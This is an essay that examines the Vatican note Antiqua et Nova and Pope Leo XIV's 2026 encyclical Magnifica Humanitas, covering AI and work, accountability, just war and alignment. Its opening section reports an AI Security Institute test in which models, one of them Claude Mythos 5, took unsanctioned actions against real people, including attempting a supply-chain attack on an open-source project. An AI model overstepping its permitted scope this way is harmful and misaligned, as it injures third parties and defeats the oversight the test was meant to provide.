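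An incident in the summer of 2026 tests both the premise and the ranking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

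In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had attempted this. The institute describes the attempt as a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own. It also calls the attempt an alignment failure, treating both the model's behaviour and the security of the test as part of the problem.

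Paragraph 45 is still roughly accurate as a description in this case. People had given the models their goal, but nobody had told them to go after strangers. An assigned goal leaves the means open, and here the means were the problem. The dicasteries insist in paragraph 41 that means matter morally as well as ends, and the warning in paragraph 45 would be better if they had applied that principle there.

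The institute itself called the incident a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape", in which harm can come from agents exceeding their instructions as well as from deliberate misuse, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Loss of control can therefore no longer be called "theoretical", but the note may still be right to rank malicious use as the more pressing danger. The agents were working under conditions that most users never get, whereas a malicious person picks the victim and keeps trying until something works. Fake images and recordings of real people already injure those they depict. The dicasteries also rank the dangers only by urgency, so they could consistently believe that loss of control will matter more in the end.

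A better criticism is that the two dangers overlap. Someone who wants to attack strangers will disable a model's filters if he can, and a model that readily attacks strangers is then what he needs. Training models to stay within their instructions protects against accidents, and training them to refuse harmful instructions also protects against attackers like him.

### Accountability and corporate power

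The incident also helps test the dicasteries' account of responsibility. In paragraph 44 they concede that it can be hard to say who is responsible when a neural network's workings are obscure and its effects appear only years later. They want human decision-makers to bear ultimate responsibility, with accountability at every stage. On these principles Anthropic would have to answer for how it trained the model, and the institute for opening the internet to it with the filters off, and neither could blame the machine. But the principles don't settle how to divide the blame between them, which a court would need to know.

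The dicasteries leave that to regulation. Read literally, their demand for accountability for all the consequences of AI could mean that a company must pay for any harm its system causes, however careful the company was. This policy, known as strict liability, is contested and would strongly affect who is willing to offer AI products. The dicasteries do not indicate whether they intend it.

In paragraph 53, Antiqua et Nova warns that a few powerful companies control the main applications of AI and could use them to manipulate opinion and the democratic process. It links this concern to the fact that no single person can oversee the enormous datasets involved, but the two problems are only loosely connected. No single person can check every transaction at a large bank, yet regulators hold banks to account. And if a government broke up the biggest AI companies, the datasets would be no easier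 to oversee. The note proposes no remedy for the concentration itself, whether through competition law, public ownership or a limit on size.

### Work

Antiqua et Nova returns to large AI companies in paragraph 64, which warns that they may keep the value their products create while the businesses using those products see little of it. Paragraph 68 extends this concern to workers. If employers use AI to replace people rather than complement them, a few may gain disproportionately while many become poorer. At the extreme, human labour could lose all economic value.

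AI can also harm workers who keep their jobs. In paragraph 67, Antiqua et Nova acknowledges that AI promises to take over mundane tasks, but says it often makes people adapt to the machine's speed. It can also deskill workers, who lose abilities or never develop them because a system does the demanding part of the job. Combined with continuous monitoring by software, this can make a skilled job rigid and repetitive.

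*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) offers some evidence on whether AI replaces workers. It compares employment by age group in occupations more and less exposed to AI, using monthly records of millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed between late 2022 and July 2025, after allowing for shocks affecting whole firms. More experienced workers in the same occupations did not see this decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

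This closely fits the dicasteries' distinction between replacing and complementing workers. But the study is observational, and exposed occupations differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Technology companies, for instance, hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. The study also found little effect on pay, so it does not yet support the fear that labour is losing its value. Its data end before the much more capable agents of 2026, which will probably change young workers' prospects, for better or worse.

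In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied deskilling at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

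Such a large drop among experienced doctors in so short a time is a reason to believe in the danger, but also to be careful with the figure. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the patients examined without AI after it was introduced may have differed from earlier ones. The harm is also closer to what the dicasteries fear for students in paragraph 81 than to the harm in paragraph 67. These doctors were still doing demanding work, but they seem to have come to rely on help that was sometimes absent.

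The dicasteries make their boldest claim about work in paragraph 70, where they quote Francis as saying the goal should not be that technological progress "increasingly replaces human work", because this would harm humanity. An economist will object that replacing work is how most people stopped being poor. About two in five American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than one in fifty do now. Machines took over the work, food became cheap, and farmers' children found other jobs. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. Protecting farm work in 1900 would have prevented much of this.

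The objection is strong against a general rule, but it assumes that people will always find new tasks that they do better or more cheaply than machines. If AI can learn those tasks as fast as people can, the farmers' children will have no new jobs to move into, which is the situation the dicasteries fear in paragraph 68. Even then, an economist could suggest taxing the gains and sharing them out, but the dicasteries would answer that money is not enough, because work is also how people grow, form relationships and contribute to a shared life. Many people do find these things in their jobs, but others find them in raising children or running a football club, and the dicasteries do not explain why a society with less paid work could not have more of that. Antiqua et Nova calls job security and just wages a high priority for the international community, but it does not explain how to decide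 which jobs machines may take.

### Other fields and the role of governments

The dicasteries treat the remaining fields similarly, welcoming AI as a help and objecting when it replaces a person. In healthcare, AI may assist with diagnosis, but they reject leaving patients with a machine instead of a person, or rationing treatment mainly by cost or efficiency. In education, it can offer tailored support and quick feedback within a relationship between teacher and student, but many systems just supply answers, and any use of AI should be transparent. They ask for careful regulation of deepfakes, which are false depictions of a person made or edited with AI, and expect everyone who shares AI-generated content to check it first. They call surveillance unjustifiable when it is used to exploit people or restrict their freedom, and, following Francis, they urge caution about algorithms that judge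 people by their past behaviour. They also point out that "the cloud" consists of machines that use a great deal of energy and water. They want sustainable solutions but set no limit on that use.

The note therefore gives governments many tasks but few instructions. Besides dealing with liability and deepfakes, they are to supervise surveillance through "appropriate regulators" (paragraph 93) and share the general work of steering AI with families, companies and international bodies, each at its proper level (paragraph 110). This is the principle of subsidiarity again, and it does not settle which level should license a powerful model or order a company to withdraw one. Some of this restraint is reasonable, since bishops have no special knowledge of licensing and detailed rules would have become outdated within two years.

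The firm rules also have difficulties. Paragraph 74 requires that decisions about a patient's treatment never be delegated to AI. Many people with diabetes already wear a pump whose algorithm adjusts their insulin every few minutes, without anyone deciding on each dose. The dicasteries could reply that the doctor and patient made the decision when they chose the pump. But a commander could say the same about launching an autonomous weapon, so the dicasteries would need to add that the patient, unlike the weapon's target, consented to the device and benefits from it.

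## How Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical used and changed the note

Press coverage of *Antiqua et Nova* in 2025 concentrated on its calls for oversight and regulation, but Thomas Banchoff pointed out in Commonweal that much of the text is about what a human being is. The commentary *AI and the Vatican* described the note as unusual for the doctrinal dicastery, which mostly publishes notes to correct errors or reject practices. Filipović read it as a summary of what the pope and various Vatican offices had already said about AI. That is a fair reading, and the note therefore left the next pope a worked-out position on the subject.

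Francis died on 21 April 2025, and on 8 May the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who took the name Leo XIV. Two days later he told the cardinals that he had chosen the name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) addressed the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now faced another industrial revolution, along with developments in AI that challenge human dignity, justice and labour.

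In June 2025, Leo quoted the note in a message to a Rome conference on AI and corporate governance to support the claim that access to data, however extensive, is not intelligence. That November he urged people who build AI to make moral discernment part of their work because, he said, every design choice expresses a vision of humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen responded with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Leo complained that political and military leaders were increasingly leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

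The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians that advises the doctrinal dicastery, then discussed the human future in *Quo vadis, humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?"), dated 9 February 2026. The encyclical followed three months later.

### The encyclical and its launch

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican published it on 25 May. It has 245 paragraphs and roughly 42,000 words, according to Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026). Much of it covers earlier popes and the principles of Catholic social teaching, and Leo does not turn to present-day AI until the third chapter.

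Popes usually leave the presentation of an encyclical to cardinals, but Leo took part himself, in the Vatican's synod hall (McLellan, National Catholic Reporter, 2026). The AI experts who attended included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. An article in Fortune (2026) described Olah as a curious choice because he is a billionaire and a self-declared atheist.

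According to Anthropic's transcript, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah said in his speech that every leading AI lab, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed commercial survival, the race to stay at the research frontier, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He therefore wanted critics free of those incentives, and he thought the Church could be one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered by AI labs alone*, no leader of a major AI firm had made this argument so prominently before.

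Olah's diagnosis supports a stronger remedy than the one he asked for. If commercial pressure sways even sincere people, critics who can only speak won't change that pressure. A law that binds every lab would, because no lab would then fall behind its competitors by behaving well. Olah did ask governments to push events in a better direction, but he proposed no rule and promised nothing on Anthropic's behalf. The old suspicion about the Rome Call, that companies gain moral credit from the Vatican while giving up little, applies here too. In his favour, he used part of his time on stage to tell people not to rely on companies like his.

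### What Leo took from the note

In paragraph 97, Leo declines to give a full treatment of AI and refers readers to existing work. Footnote 123 lists *Antiqua et Nova* first. He also cites it in paragraph 101 on the energy AI consumes, paragraph 104 on the values built into technology, and paragraph 105 on accountability.

*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 41 that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators. For example, a program that ranks job applicants reflects somebody's idea of a good employee, even if nobody wrote that idea down. A company therefore can't defend a product by calling it a neutral tool. Leo relies on this premise when he later criticizes the people who choose an AI system's values.

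Leo also keeps the note's main thesis. Paragraph 99 restates the distinction between human and artificial intelligence, and the encyclical rejects the idea that present AI systems are persons. *Magnifica Humanitas*, an introductory page from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, summarizes the encyclical as making human dignity the criterion for technical progress. This is close to the test that the note took from Francis.

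*Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* says the encyclical differs from the note in scope and authority, since two Vatican departments had laid the groundwork and a pope was now making AI part of social teaching in his own name. This is correct but incomplete, because Leo also departed from the note on technical descriptions and several policy questions without saying so. The encyclical's higher rank gives Catholics more reason to take its moral principles seriously, but doesn't make its technical descriptions more accurate.

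### Cultivated more than built

*Antiqua et Nova* describes AI systems as governed by processes that designers and programmers have established (paragraph 45). In paragraph 98 of the encyclical, Leo instead writes that current systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers do not design every detail but "create a framework within which the intelligence 'grows'". He adds that the systems' inner workings remain largely unknown.

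This is a better description of how companies make language models. Engineers choose a network's structure, the training data and a measure of success. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well by that measure, and nobody chooses the individual numbers. Olah made the same contrast at the launch, saying that people understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, whereas AI models grow on a vast inheritance of human speech and thought. He compared the result to bringing a fictional character to life.

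A reader who follows Leo's reference back to the note will find an older account of the technology, and should prefer paragraph 98 where the two conflict. The difference affects who is responsible for harm. If programmers had specified a system's behaviour, a harmful act could usually be traced to a faulty instruction and whoever wrote it. A cultivated system may contain no such instruction. Its developer is then responsible much as a dog's owner is, for having raised the animal and let it out, and the question becomes how much testing was enough.

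Paragraph 98 also makes paragraph 99 harder to defend. If nobody knows much about what happens inside these systems, it is unclear how Leo can be confident about what does not happen there. Olah raised this difficulty a few feet away from him. He said his team keeps finding things it cannot explain, including evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this meant and asked for continued discernment.

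Leo has a reply to part of this, since one can know without looking inside a model that it has no human body or human life. But whether a model feels anything is a different question from whether it thinks as humans do, and Olah's uncertainty about feeling fits paragraph 98 better than a flat denial would. His findings don't prove that models feel, either, because a system trained on human writing about grief could be expected to develop some internal representation of grief whether or not it ever grieves.

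### Slowing down, choosing values and disarming

The dicasteries worried about what the pace of change would do to workers who have to keep up with it and to a culture that may forget whatever computers cannot measure, but they did not propose slowing AI down. In paragraph 106, Leo allows that a slower pace may be the right one. The argument for slowing down is that schools, courts and labour markets take years to adapt, while a new generation of models appears every few months. The usual objection is that a company or country that slows down alone gives the lead to a less careful rival. The pressures Olah listed give this objection weight. Around that time, Anthropic announced a $65 billion fundraising at a valuation of $965 billion, a price at which investors do not expect a pause, and a confidential draft filing of the kind that precedes a stock market listing.

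However, the objection applies only when one party slows down alone. Slowing down together requires international agreement, which Vatican diplomats turned to next.

Paragraph 107 contains the encyclical's argument best known among people who work on AI safety, who use "alignment" to mean the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match human intentions or values. Leo writes that we cannot be satisfied with "merely calling for the moralization of machines", and that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values. If a company wanted to swing an election, for example, a model better aligned with the company's wishes would give it more power to do so, and everyone else would be worse off than with a less obedient model.

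In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI risk, calls this paragraph a highlight. People who work on AI risk have good reason to agree with it, since hardly any of them believe the technical problem is the only one. But giving more people a say doesn't solve the technical problem. A parliament could choose a model's values after a long and fair debate, and engineers might still be unable to instil them. In the British government test described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project because training had failed to produce what the developers wanted, not because a small group had picked that as a value.

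Leo does discuss alignment, and his complaint that it is insufficient presupposes that it has some value. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* makes the opposite mistake about his view. It praises him for wasting no time on alignment, which it considers a two-dimensional way of thinking about machine ethics, and for dealing with present harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

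Olah conceded that a few companies should not choose a model's values alone when he said that a model's character is a question for religion, philosophy and society at large. He did not say who would make the final decision, and for now the developer does. Wider participation would also bring disagreement, because believers, atheists, liberals and conservatives will want different things from a machine that talks to their children. Francis had admitted to the G7 leaders that a single global ranking of values may be impossible. Letting users and communities adjust a model within limits that nearly everyone accepts would partly solve the problem, but someone would still have to set the limits.

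In paragraph 110, Leo says that AI must be "disarmed". "The word is strong, I know, but deliberately chosen", he said at the launch, because the moment needed words that attract attention. The demand covers more than weapons, though it is easy to misread as being about them alone. The paragraph is part of the general discussion of AI, directly after the passages about speed and concentrated power and 87 paragraphs before the rules on military use begin. In his first greeting as pope, Leo wished the world a peace that is "unarmed and disarming", by which he meant a way of dealing with others as well as an absence of guns. Applied to AI, the word suggests taking the technology out of a contest for dominance, whether between armies or companies.

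Disarming AI is a better slogan than "ethical scrutiny", the note's phrase for military AI, but it is less clear as a policy. A government can disarm a missile by removing its warhead, and an inspector can check that this was done. Most of what makes a general-purpose AI model dangerous also makes it useful, so there is often no separate dangerous part to remove.

### Just war

Leo's sharpest break with the note concerns war. In paragraph 192, he states that just war theory, the body of Christian thought about when a state may fight and how, is outdated. Antiqua et Nova had argued that autonomous weapons undermine the principle of war as a last resort in legitimate self-defence, which is one of the theory's traditional conditions. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, lists others: the aggressor's damage must be lasting, grave and certain; there must be serious prospects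 of success; and the fighting must not cause worse evils than it removes.

Francis had already written in his encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* (2020) that the power of modern weapons had made it very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war. The argument is that weapons that can destroy cities make the last condition on the Catechism's list nearly impossible to meet, and that governments have used the theory as a checklist for wars they had already decided on.

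Critics of this move can answer that misuse of a standard is a reason to apply it honestly. A country under invasion still has to decide whether to fight, and its neighbours have to judge whether it is in the right. Anyone who thinks it may defend itself will want to require that the attack be serious, that talks have failed and that the defence not be wildly destructive, which are the old conditions reworded. Only a complete pacifist can do without them, and Catholic teaching has not been pacifist.

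The argument against autonomous weapons largely survives the change. If hardly any war is justified, a weapon that makes war easier to start is worse than the dicasteries thought. The Vatican also still uses the theory's rules on how to fight. The Holy See's paper for the Geneva conference in November 2026, six months after paragraph 192, relied on proportionality and the distinction between fighters and civilians. Both principles are now part of international law and no longer depend on the theory. The most sensible reading is that Leo rejects the use of the theory to justify starting wars.

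Leo then sets specific criteria and requirements for military AI, in paragraphs 197 to 200, and opposes entrusting lethal decisions to machines. The dicasteries agree on that last point, so his disagreement with just war theory does not change the note's central rule.

### Work and the global poor

The encyclical's fourth chapter deals with work, which took up only a few paragraphs of the note. The worries are much the same. The Contrarian's summary of the encyclical names lost and degraded labour, and the dicasteries had warned about replacement and deskilling. But the encyclical's signing date recalls Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour, which raises expectations that it will do more than warn. Leo XIII regretted the condition of factory workers, but he also defended their right to form associations and argued that a wage must be enough to support a frugal worker, even if the worker had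 agreed to less.

Olah thinks AI may displace human labour on a very large scale, and at the launch he called support for displaced workers a moral imperative if that happens. But a handful of wealthy countries are developing the technology, and he said of sharing the gains globally, "We do not have a mechanism for this". Neither the note nor most discussion of AI and jobs has dealt with this problem.

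The usual answer fails when AI replaces workers in one country and the profits arise in another. If AI replaces call-centre workers in Ohio, the United States can tax the companies that profit and pay the workers something. If it replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the profits may still arise in California, where the Philippine government can't tax them. Foreign aid would have to fill the gap, and voters in rich countries would have to agree to it just when they were worried about their own jobs. Cheaper services would help poor countries too, perhaps a great deal in medicine and teaching, but they would not replace lost wages.

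### Supporters and critics

Catholic reactions were mostly positive. In the National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’*, specialists praised Leo for judging AI by established principles such as solidarity, subsidiarity and the common good. The theologian Thomas Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, found Leo measured in judging the technology's promises and risks. Amaury Giraud's *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism* traced what Leo borrows from older papal traditions.

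People who worry about AI catastrophe were more divided. In *Pope Leo's first AI encyclical*, John Clark Levin recommended the document to readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a central subject. He called it a powerful invitation to work on questions that he thinks will decide humanity's future. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, was very happy that a pope takes AI seriously and agreed with Leo that people can steer the technology and should not leave it to markets and strategic rivalry. But he also found the document weird, with "flaws and central errors", and noted that much of it is not about AI.

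That last complaint is true, but an encyclical adds to a tradition, and bishops who have to apply Leo's letter will want to see how it follows from what earlier popes taught. A complaint about existential risk is harder to answer, because Leo does not discuss superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova*, though shorter and humbler, mentions both the hope for such systems and the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

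One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTMH* suspected a religious reason, that the end of humanity by AI would be hard to reconcile with the Second Coming of Christ. The note is good evidence against this, because the doctrinal dicastery helped write its passage saying that existential risk demands serious attention. More likely, Leo preferred to write about dangers that people can already see. Another commenter thought he had taken the image of AI as something grown from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and regretted that he took nothing else. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The image is too common among researchers to show that Leo got it from them. But it does lead towards their worry, because a system whose details developers did not design may not have the goals they wanted. In paragraph 98, Leo accepts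 that developers do not design these details, but he does not go on to raise that worry.

A commenter on Levin's post also pointed to a claim that a language model had plausibly written part of the encyclical. Style is poor evidence for this, particularly in a text published in several languages. If the claim were true, it would be embarrassing, because the dicasteries had asked students and researchers to be open about their use of AI, but it wouldn't affect the quality of the arguments.

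### After the launch

The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* (2026) reported that by July the Holy See was stressing international cooperation on AI, and that the encyclical was still shaping debate outside the Church. Leo used the language of disarmament again in late October, when he encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva on autonomous weapons.

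The encyclical's contribution to that diplomacy is hard to isolate because Vatican diplomats were already asking for a moratorium under Francis. Leo added a memorable word and the authority of an encyclical.
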